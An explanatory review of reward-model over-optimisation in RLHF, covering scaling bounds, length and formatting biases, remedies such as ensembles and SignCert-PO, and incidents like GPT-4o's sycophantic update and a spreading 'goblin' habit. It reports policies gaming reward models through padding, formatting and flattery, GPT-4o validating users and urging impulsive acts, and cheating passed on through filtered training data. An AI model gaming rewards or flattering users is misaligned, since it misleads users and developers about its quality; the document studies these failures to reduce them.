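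These results come mostly from one task, although the pattern also appeared with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and with Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Llama 3's largest models are far bigger than any in the study. The trend with size suggests they would be more robust, but nobody has shown where their quality peaks.

### How much optimisation the data can support

A developer who collects more comparisons should be able to optimise harder before quality falls. Ali Aouad, Aymane El Gadarri and Vivek Farias of MIT ask how much harder in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, published in September 2026. Their answer is that the best possible gain in gold reward grows roughly as

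√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget, the divergence that the developer allows.

In their theory, each possible response has an independent gold reward from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Only a fraction p of the responses are suitable for a given prompt. They prove that the gain over the starting policy can't exceed

σ√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

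Each part of the bound has a simple explanation:

- **The KL budget.** If rewards are normally distributed, a policy that moves K nats from its starting point can raise its average reward by at most σ√(2K). For best-of-30, at 2.4 nats, this is 2.21σ, compared with the 2.04σ that a perfect reward model would achieve.
- **The data.** M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and the policy knows nothing about the others. It can therefore do no better than pick the best of about 2pM suitable responses. The expected maximum of n normal variables grows roughly as σ√(2 log n).

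When p = 1 and the KL budget is large enough that the number of comparisons limits the bound, the bound is 4.94σ with 100,000 comparisons and 5.39σ with a million. Ten times as many comparisons therefore raise it by only about 9%. The KL budget that matches the data rises from 12.2 to 14.5 nats. Going above the matching budget can't raise the bound, and in practice it risks over-optimisation.

The researchers also construct cases that come close to the bound. They take about √(2M) responses and compare every pair, which gives a full ranking. When M and K are large, the gain is then smaller than the bound by a factor of at most about √2, even if the labels are noisy.

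The team used a 70-billion-parameter reward model from NVIDIA as the gold reward. They sampled 600 responses from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 chat model for each of 1,000 prompts, covering code, mathematics and other topics. They paired the responses into 300,000 comparisons and trained proxy reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and all 300,000 of them. For each proxy, they tried best-of-N up to N = 8,192 on 128 new prompts and recorded the highest gold reward at any N.

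When the labels had no noise, the square root of log M explained 97 to 99% of the variation in this peak (R²). For the smallest proxy, it explained 99.2%, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The curves for log M and its square root have almost the same shape between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and only the larger proxies gave statistically significant evidence for the square root. With realistic noise, which changed about a third of the labels, R² was 95 to 96%.

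With or without the square root, each tenfold increase in data brings a modest gain. The fit is weaker evidence about the height of the bound, because each curve had two free constants. The team also found each peak by looking at the gold reward, which a developer doesn't have.

Several of the theory's assumptions are also unrealistic. It treats responses as independent, but two programs that differ by one comment are about equally good, and a reward model can learn about one from the other. The theory also doesn't explain why quality falls. Its proxy is the best estimate the data allows, so optimising too hard against it stops helping but does no harm. Actual reward models can be badly wrong about unfamiliar responses.

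The gold reward again came from a model rather than people, and the team trained no policies. Besides best-of-N, they tested a method that reweights a fixed set of samples to imitate the ideal result of PPO with a KL penalty. Neither method can move as far from the starting model's usual responses as PPO can.

### When several rewards each have their own peak

When developers combine several rewards, the rewards may also stop being useful at different points. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) studied this by training GPT-2, a small early language model, to write the next line of an everyday conversation. They used two automatic rewards. One, METEOR, measures how closely the model's wording matches the line a person wrote. The other checks whether the two lines have the same intent, such as asking a question or giving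 information.

They averaged six other metrics of wording and variety as a stand-in for quality. When they trained on either reward alone, this quality score first rose and then fell. They call the reward value at which the score starts to fall the "proxy point".

Moskovitz and colleagues fitted a surface that predicts quality from both rewards together. Its highest point differed from the pair of proxy points found by training on each reward separately, which they attribute to correlation between the rewards. If raising one reward also raises the other, the best value at which to stop raising the first depends on the value of the second.

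They then used the proxy points as targets. In their best method, the policy has to stay as close as possible to the original model while bringing each reward to its target. The algorithm adjusts each reward's weight during training. A reward below its target gets a positive weight, and one above it can get a negative weight, which pushes it back down.

This method produced better quality than PPO with fixed weights, even though the team gave both methods the same number of preliminary runs to find their settings. It was also more stable when training ran for three times as long. Targets from the joint surface worked better than the separate proxy points, and moving the targets up or down by 10% made the results worse. The method therefore seems to need fairly accurate targets, and finding them requires some access to the true measure of quality.

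The evidence is limited to one small model, one dataset and two rewards. Moskovitz and colleagues chose their quality score because it showed over-optimisation with both rewards, and they say it isn't meant to represent human preferences. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) later applied the same approach to a learned reward model, but with only one reward, so it couldn't test how several rewards interact.

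### What this means for a model that covers several capabilities

A reward model like Llama 3's gives one score, but its errors probably differ between capabilities, so quality may peak at a different point in training on coding prompts than on chat prompts. *The Perfect Blend*, a paper on multi-task training, similarly argues that separate reward models may each have their own flaws, which makes it impractical to stop optimising all of them at the same point.

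Suppose the two columns in the earlier best-of-N table describe two capabilities, with β = 0.2 for chat and β = 0.4 for code, and that 80% of the prompts are chat. The average gold reward over all prompts peaks at N ≈ 210. At that point, the gold reward for chat is close to its maximum, but the gold reward for code has fallen to 0.35 from a peak of 0.62. A developer who looked only at the average would see steady improvement up to this point and miss the decline in code.

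With best-of-N, the developer could use fewer samples for code. Limiting optimisation for code alone is harder with PPO, because one policy learns from all the prompts, and training on one capability can change its responses in another.

The MIT bound suggests that fewer comparisons for a capability matter less than one might expect. If Llama 3 had as many comparisons as Meta collected for Llama 2, about 1.2 million would be general English and 98,000 would be code. If only a capability's own comparisons helped with it, and everything else were equal, the bound would be about 9% lower for code than for general English. The matching KL budget would be 12.2 nats for code and 14.7 for general English.

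These figures are illustrative, and "everything else equal" is a strong condition. A reward model's errors also depend on how well annotators can judge the task and how varied the task's responses are, and the bound includes neither factor.

Nobody seems to have measured these curves separately for each capability of a single reward model. Gao and colleagues used a broad range of instructions and the MIT team used a mixture that included code and mathematics, but their main results are averages over all prompts. Repeating the MIT experiment with the prompts sorted by capability would be fairly easy, because it needs no policy training. It would take more compute to find out whether the peaks stay in the same places when one policy trains on all the capabilities at once.

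## What policies exploit, and what reduces it

When the score rises while quality falls, the policy has usually found a way to raise its score without improving its responses, which researchers call reward hacking. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports that the most common form is amplifying surface features that tend to accompany high scores, such as length, formatting, politeness and agreement with the user. A policy can change these more easily than it can improve its reasoning.

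### Length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of PPO's gain in reward comes from longer responses. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama policies on three tasks, each with its own reward model. People labelled the preference pairs for general questions, and the labels for technical questions came from Stack Exchange votes. For conversation, a language model wrote one response meant to be better and one meant to be worse. PPO made responses longer on every task, raising the average on general questions from 100 to 230 tokens.

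The researchers then grouped the responses by length into 20-token ranges and compared rewards before and after PPO within each range. On general questions, the overall reward rose by 0.82 but the reward at a given length rose by only 0.02, so about 98% of the gain came from longer responses. The share was 73% for conversation and 47% for technical questions, where responses were already close to the length limit. The 98% figure is rough because few responses from before and after PPO had similar lengths. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, the share was 85%.

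Next, they replaced the reward model with a formula that depends only on length:

reward = 1 − |length / target − 1|.

The table shows how often language models acting as judges preferred each method's responses to those of the SFT model:

| | General questions | Technical questions | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the learned reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| PPO with the length formula | 56% | 59% | 64% |
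| Longest of eight SFT responses | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The formula did about as well as the reward model. The judges' preference for long responses may explain part of this result, but not all of it. On general questions and conversation, picking the longest of eight responses gave longer ones than the formula did, but the judges liked them less. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty matters because repetitive padding would move the policy far from the SFT model, so the policy has to lengthen its responses with more descriptive detail.

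The preference data favoured length only slightly, with the longer response winning 56% to 63% of pairs. The reward models favoured it much more strongly, with a correlation of 0.55 to 0.72 between score and length among eight responses to the same prompt. The reward models made low-confidence predictions on most of their training pairs, and their confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly favoured the longer response. A small set of easy pairs in which the longer response won may therefore have strongly influenced training.

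### Formatting and tone

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) tested for formatting biases by taking responses with a feature, such as bold text, and making copies without it. They built 200 pairs for each feature and recorded how often a judge or reward model preferred the version with the feature. An unbiased judge or reward model would prefer it about 50% of the time.

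| | Bold | Lists | Emojis | Exclamation marks | Links | Affirmative tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo as judge | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% | 80.5% | 87.3% | 88.8% |
| Skywork-Critic, a generative reward model | 99.3% | 88.8% | 97.3% | 77.8% | 75.0% | 85.0% |
| FsfairX, a Bradley–Terry reward model | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% | 28.5% | 64.5% | 59.5% |
| ArmoRM | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% | 34.5% | 27.0% | 28.5% |

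All four strongly favoured bold text, but they disagreed about most other features. Training a policy on GPT-4's judgements would reward an affirmative tone, while training it on ArmoRM's scores would discourage one. People shared some of these preferences, though generally less strongly than GPT-4. In data from a public site where users compare chatbots, the winning responses contained more bold text, lists and exclamation marks.

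Very little data can create such a bias. Zhang and colleagues started with a dataset of at most 71,600 pairs, from which they had removed every response with bold text. A reward model trained on the rest preferred bold text 57.5% of the time. When they added about 500 pairs in which the bold version won, equal to 0.7% of the data, the preference rose to 88%. Adding the same proportion of pairs favouring lists raised the preference for lists from 51% to 77.5%. Each of Llama 3's smaller capabilities supplied much more than 0.7% of its comparisons, so a formatting bias in one capability's data could plausibly affect scores for the others.

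Policies picked up these biases, especially when the reward model scored new responses throughout training. PPO and repeated rounds of DPO increased the use of bold text and lists more than DPO on a fixed set of responses did. After one round of DPO on 20,000 prompts, the policy was about as biased as one trained offline on 60,000.

Llama 3's developers found similar habits in their early data, which contained too many apologies, emojis and exclamation marks. They used rules to remove or edit the affected examples, and limited the share containing phrases such as "I'm sorry". They don't trace these habits to the reward model, and other parts of the fine-tuning data could also have caused them.

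### Agreement with the user

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and the new version was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, whose relative weights shape the result, according to its post *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update discussed in the post added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

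To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the primary signal gives an honest answer 1 point more than a flattering one, and each of two changes shifts the total by 0.6 points towards flattery. The honest answer still wins by 0.4 points with either change alone, but the flattering answer wins by 0.2 when both are made.

OpenAI's tests did not catch the sycophancy. The new model did well on standard evaluations, but none of the evaluations used to approve a release measured sycophancy. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and released it. Such trials use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among their measures, and the new reward signal used the same kind of data. A model that had learned to earn approval by agreeing with people would therefore tend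 to do well in the trial too.

The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which VentureBeat (2025) dates to April 29, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. It has since said it will test for sycophancy before releases and treat such problems as a reason to block a release.

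Both posts give OpenAI's own explanation, which it calls an early assessment. Neither post reports an experiment that removes one signal at a time, so it is unclear how much the thumbs ratings contributed.

### A habit that spread beyond its reward

After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175% more often than before, usually in metaphors. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the "Nerdy" personality, which users could choose, produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. Nerdy responses therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses.

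Engineers compared responses to the same task with and without creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets they checked, the reward signal for the Nerdy personality tended to score the responses with creature words higher. OpenAI had applied that reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but during training, mentions of goblins increased by nearly the same proportion in responses without those instructions.

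OpenAI attributes the spread to transfer within reinforcement learning, and says that reusing the model's own responses can reinforce it. For example, if a rewarded response mentions a goblin and developers add that response to the SFT data, the next model uses the word more readily. OpenAI's engineers found many such examples in the SFT data for GPT-5.5. Rejection sampling could also pass on a habit, as filtered SFT data passed on cheating in the Countdown-Code experiment.

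OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training, so the company added an instruction to suppress these words in Codex, its coding agent. Mentioning goblins is mostly harmless, but the same process could spread a worse habit from one capability to another, and a test limited to the setting where the reward applied would miss it.

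### Several reward models instead of one

An ensemble is a group of reward models that all score the same response. Ideally, their scores are similar for good responses and differ for responses that exploit a flaw in just one model. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, by Coste and colleagues, studies two cautious ways to combine the scores. One uses the lowest score, and the other lowers the average when the scores differ.

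Suppose three reward models give a padded answer 3.0, 2.8 and 0.5, and a plain one 2.0, 1.9 and 1.8. The padded answer wins if answers are ranked by average score, 2.1 to 1.9, but loses if they are ranked by lowest score, 0.5 to 1.8. If the third model also rewards padding and gives the padded answer 2.9, that answer wins whether answers are ranked by average or lowest score, and the close agreement between the models makes the wrong result look certain.

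Coste and colleagues found that ensembles reduce reward hacking when a larger reward model stands in for people. In *Helping or Herding?* (2024), Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles don't eliminate it, because policies still exploit a misleading feature that every member rewards. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) describes both findings and reports a further test of an ensemble. The ensemble raised the win rate against human-written responses from 26.9% with a single reward model to 38.3% for a 1.5-billion-parameter policy following general instructions, but lowered the win rate from 21.0% to 6.1% for a 1-billion-parameter policy writing summaries. The ensemble used smaller reward models to keep the total size similar, but larger ones did not improve the result on summaries.

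Ensemble members can share errors because they share preference data or a pre-trained checkpoint. A bias shared by most annotators reaches every member, just as it survives weight averaging in WARM. Where the preference data gives little guidance, a reward model relies on what it learned in pre-training, as the "freedom" and "love" results for Llama and Gemma suggest. Members that start from the same checkpoint begin with identical hidden states, and changing the data order or the randomly initialised output layer may not be enough to make their errors differ. Using several pre-trained checkpoints would address this problem but not the annotators' bias, and it requires more resources.

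### Giving length and format their own score

ODIN, a 2024 method, gives the reward model two outputs, one for quality and one for length. During training, the sum of the two scores is used to predict people's choices. An extra term in the loss pushes the quality score's correlation with length towards zero and the length score's towards one. Developers then use only the quality score to train the policy.

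Zhang and colleagues adapted this to formatting, with a count of bold words or list items in place of length. The extra term is

|correlation of quality score with count| − correlation of format score with count.

Bold text is rare, so many training batches contained none and the correlation was unstable. The team fixed this by sorting pairs by whether they contained the feature and dropping the term for batches without it. For the test, they removed RewardBench pairs in which only one response had the formatting.

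| | Prefers bold | Prefers lists | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 89.0% | 92.5% | 98.3% | 71.4% | 83.1% | 85.1% |
| Separate score for format | 50.5% | 53.0% | 97.2% | 72.8% | 82.9% | 89.7% |
| All pairs with the formatting deleted | 49.0% | 52.5% | 92.2% | 64.4% | 75.5% | 81.4% |

Separate scores nearly removed both biases with little loss of accuracy, and reasoning improved. Deleting the pairs also removed the biases, but it discarded 57% of the data and made the reward model worse in every category.

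To remove the correlation between reward and an unwanted feature, the developer has to know the feature in advance and be able to count it, which is easy for bold words but hard for flattery. Removing the correlation entirely may also go too far, because a proof may need more steps than a greeting, and a numbered list may be the best format for instructions. A reward model that covers several capabilities might need a different correction for each.

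### Keeping only what the prompt calls for

Some methods try to remove irrelevant features without specifying which ones. InfoRM uses an information bottleneck, which limits how much information about the response reaches the score. In training, the model has to predict people's choices from a compressed summary of the response, so it should drop details that don't help. But length helped predict those choices in all three of Singhal's datasets, so a bottleneck may well keep information about length.

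Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, instead check how well a response relates to its prompt. They assume that part of a response follows from the prompt's intention and part, such as padding or flattery, does not. They train a small decoder to reconstruct a numerical representation of the prompt from the response alone, using four responses to each of 20,000 prompts. Padding and tone vary among the four, so the decoder should learn to rely on what the responses have in common. A large reconstruction error suggests that the response has little to do with the prompt.

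The error then enters the ranking loss:

−log σ(r_c − r_r + k(s_c − s_r)),

where s_c and s_r are the errors for the chosen and rejected responses, and k sets their influence. Suppose the chosen response scores 0.8 higher. An ordinary loss pushes the two scores apart with a strength of 0.31. If the chosen response also fits the prompt better and the extra term is −0.5, the strength rises to 0.43. If it fits worse and the term is +0.5, the strength falls to 0.21. The reward model therefore learns less from choices that the prompt doesn't explain.

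The decoder preferred an original response to a longer or more flattering rewrite 87.7% of the time. It did no better than guessing at telling chosen responses from rejected ones, so it can supplement the labels but not replace them.

With a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, the method raised RewardBench accuracy from 83.2% to 86.8%. Reasoning improved from 82.9% to 89.9% and Chat Hard from 63.4% to 68.9%, while ordinary chat fell by 1.7 points and safety by 1.5. With a 2-billion-parameter model, overall accuracy rose from 72.5% to 74.5%, below the 75.5% reached by RRM, a competing method that adds counterexamples to the training data. Safety fell from 83.2% to 79.1%. These results use the value of k that performed best, so they are probably somewhat optimistic.

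The method's design makes it less accurate on safety, because a good answer to a request for bomb-making instructions is a refusal, which reveals less about the prompt than a harmful answer would. Lu and colleagues switch off the extra term in extreme cases, about 7% of the data, but this only partly solves the problem. The method can also favour a response that is on topic but false.

The effect on selected responses was small. In best-of-8 sampling on AlpacaEval, the win rate stayed at 41.0%, and the win rate after correcting for length rose from 48.3% to 49.9%.

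### Preparing for unfamiliar prompts

A reward model may also fail because the prompts it is used on differ from those in its training data. Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, train the reward model on the mixture of examples that gives it the highest loss, within a set distance of the original mixture. In each batch, the algorithm moves weight from the pairs with the lowest loss to those with the highest. For example, in a batch of ten pairs, each pair normally has a weight of 0.1. If the algorithm may move 10% of the total weight, the pair with the highest loss gets 0.2 and the pair with the lowest loss gets zero.

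The team trained models with 2 and 7 billion parameters on one preference dataset and tested them on two others. Accuracy improved on average, with a large gain on reasoning. They also applied the same principle to DPO and reinforcement learning, and both did better on unfamiliar data.

This could help a capability with few comparisons, since a reward model that has learned little about code will have high losses on coding pairs. But a mislabelled pair also has a high loss, so the method may give extra weight to annotators' mistakes. The proofs that the algorithms converge cover only simplified models, such as a reward that is a weighted sum of fixed features.

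### Changing the score before the policy sees it

Reward shaping means adjusting the reward model's score before using it for training. The log-sigmoid transformation, which stops rewarding further improvements to an already good response, is one form. Singhal and colleagues tried two others. The first subtracts a running average from the scores and divides by their standard deviation. The second adds

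(1 − length / N) × standard deviation of the scores,

where N is a length limit. If N is 200, a response of 100 tokens gains half a standard deviation and one of 300 tokens loses half.

They compared these with a stronger KL penalty. Each cell gives the average length and the win rate against ordinary PPO, so a figure below 50% means worse responses:

| | General questions | Technical questions | Conversation |
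|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 230 tokens | 257 tokens | 94 tokens |
| Rescaled scores | 128 tokens, 49% | 249 tokens, 46% | 82 tokens, 41% |
| Length penalty | Training failed | Training failed | 72 tokens, 44% |
| Stronger KL penalty | 120 tokens, 45% | 250 tokens, 45% | 97 tokens, 43% |

Most of the changes shortened the responses, but they never raised the win rate above 50%. Responses were still longer than the SFT model's. Some of the lower win rates may reflect the judges' own preference for length. But when training with a length penalty fails altogether, it suggests that the policy had improved little besides length.

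### Ignoring scores that could easily flip

Ono and colleagues keep the reward model unchanged but change how the policy learns from it. In the version of GRPO they use, a response's advantage is its score minus the group's average. If the advantage has the wrong sign, training moves the policy in the wrong direction.

Their method, SignCert-PO, estimates how easily each sign could flip. It asks how much the weights η in the reward model's output layer would have to change before the advantage reached zero. The answer is

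Δ = |advantage| / distance between the response's hidden state and the group's average hidden state.

The method then multiplies the advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε is the size of error to guard against. Suppose ε is 0.2. A response with an advantage of 2.0 and a distance of 4 has a Δ of 0.5, so its advantage shrinks to 1.2. One with an advantage of 0.2 and a distance of 2 has a Δ of 0.1, so its advantage becomes −0.2. The policy learns to avoid the second response, because a small error in the reward model could account for its good score.

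The researchers trained small Pythia and Qwen2.5 policies and had a stronger model compare the results with human-written responses. "Best alternative" is the highest win rate among the ensemble and two other methods:

| | Summaries, Pythia 1B | Summaries, Qwen 1.5B | Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | Summaries, Qwen 3B | Instructions, Qwen 1.5B | Instructions, Qwen 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 15.7% | 27.3% | 25.2% | 35.6% | 37.8% | 47.9% |
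| Ordinary training | 21.0% | 66.9% | 63.6% | 89.9% | 26.9% | 42.3% |
| Best alternative | 47.0% | 78.3% | 69.1% | 90.0% | 38.3% | 48.6% |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0% | 66.0% | 72.0% | 91.2% | 48.6% | 50.8% |

On general instructions, ordinary training made both policies worse than the SFT model, while SignCert-PO improved them. SignCert-PO helped most with the smallest policy, which also had the smallest reward model, and when there were few preference pairs. The gain was tiny for summaries with the 3-billion-parameter model, and on Qwen 1.5B an alternative clearly outperformed SignCert-PO. SignCert-PO added almost no time to each training step.

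SignCert-PO still needs a KL penalty, because quality collapsed under a very weak one with or without the method. It also can't correct an error that the reward model makes with a wide margin, because the sign then looks safe. For example, if padding greatly raises a response's score, the method will treat the high score as reliable. The team chose every method's settings using the stronger model's judgements. A developer training on people's preferences would need fresh human ratings instead.

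### Changing the comparisons

Much of the length bias comes from the data, so Singhal and colleagues also tried discarding response pairs until the longer and shorter responses won equally often at each difference in length. On technical questions, this removed the reward model's correlation with length. The resulting policy wrote shorter responses than the SFT model, and judges preferred them to ordinary PPO's 57% of the time. On general questions, however, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. In conversation, the correlation hardly changed, and the policy won only 44% of comparisons.

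Another approach added training pairs in which a poor answer to the right question is preferred to a good answer to a different question. This lowered the correlation with length on all three tasks without reducing accuracy. The policy's win rate was 58% on technical questions, 49% on general ones and 44% in conversation, so neither change worked on every task.

Balancing old pairs adds no data about the policy's new responses. In the summary experiments, Ono and colleagues found that the reward model's accuracy on the policy's responses fell towards 50% as ordinary training moved the policy away from the SFT model. New comparisons from the current policy, such as those in Llama 2's weekly batches and Llama 3's six rounds, address this directly, because annotators can mark down a new trick once it appears. Neither project published a version without the new data, so the size of the benefit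 is unknown.

A cheaper option is to reweight the old comparisons so that pairs resembling the current policy's responses count for more. Ono and colleagues attribute this method to earlier work by some of the same researchers. Reweighting can't help if the policy has started writing a kind of response that no annotator has compared.

Fresh feedback also has to come from people who notice the problem. ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were recent and came from real users, but they could reward agreement, so more of them would probably have made GPT-4o more sycophantic.

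### Where the remedies have been tested

Most of these experiments cover one kind of task at a time, and some test only the reward model:

| Remedy | Tasks tested | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble, in Ono's comparison | Summaries and general instructions | Trained policies |
| Separate score for format | Chat, safety and reasoning | Reward-model accuracy |
| Reconstructing the prompt | Chat, safety and reasoning; best-of-8 on chat only | Reward-model accuracy and selected responses |
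| Training for the worst mixture | Unfamiliar datasets, including reasoning | Reward-model accuracy and trained policies |
| Reward shaping and balanced data, in Singhal's experiments | General questions, technical questions and conversation, each with its own reward model | Trained policies |
| SignCert-PO | Summaries and general instructions | Trained policies |

The tests that cover several capabilities are useful because some remedies help one capability and harm another. Reconstructing the prompt improved reasoning but weakened safety, which an experiment on summaries would not have shown. None of the tests covers tool use or languages other than English, two of the areas where Llama 3's reward model had the fewest comparisons.
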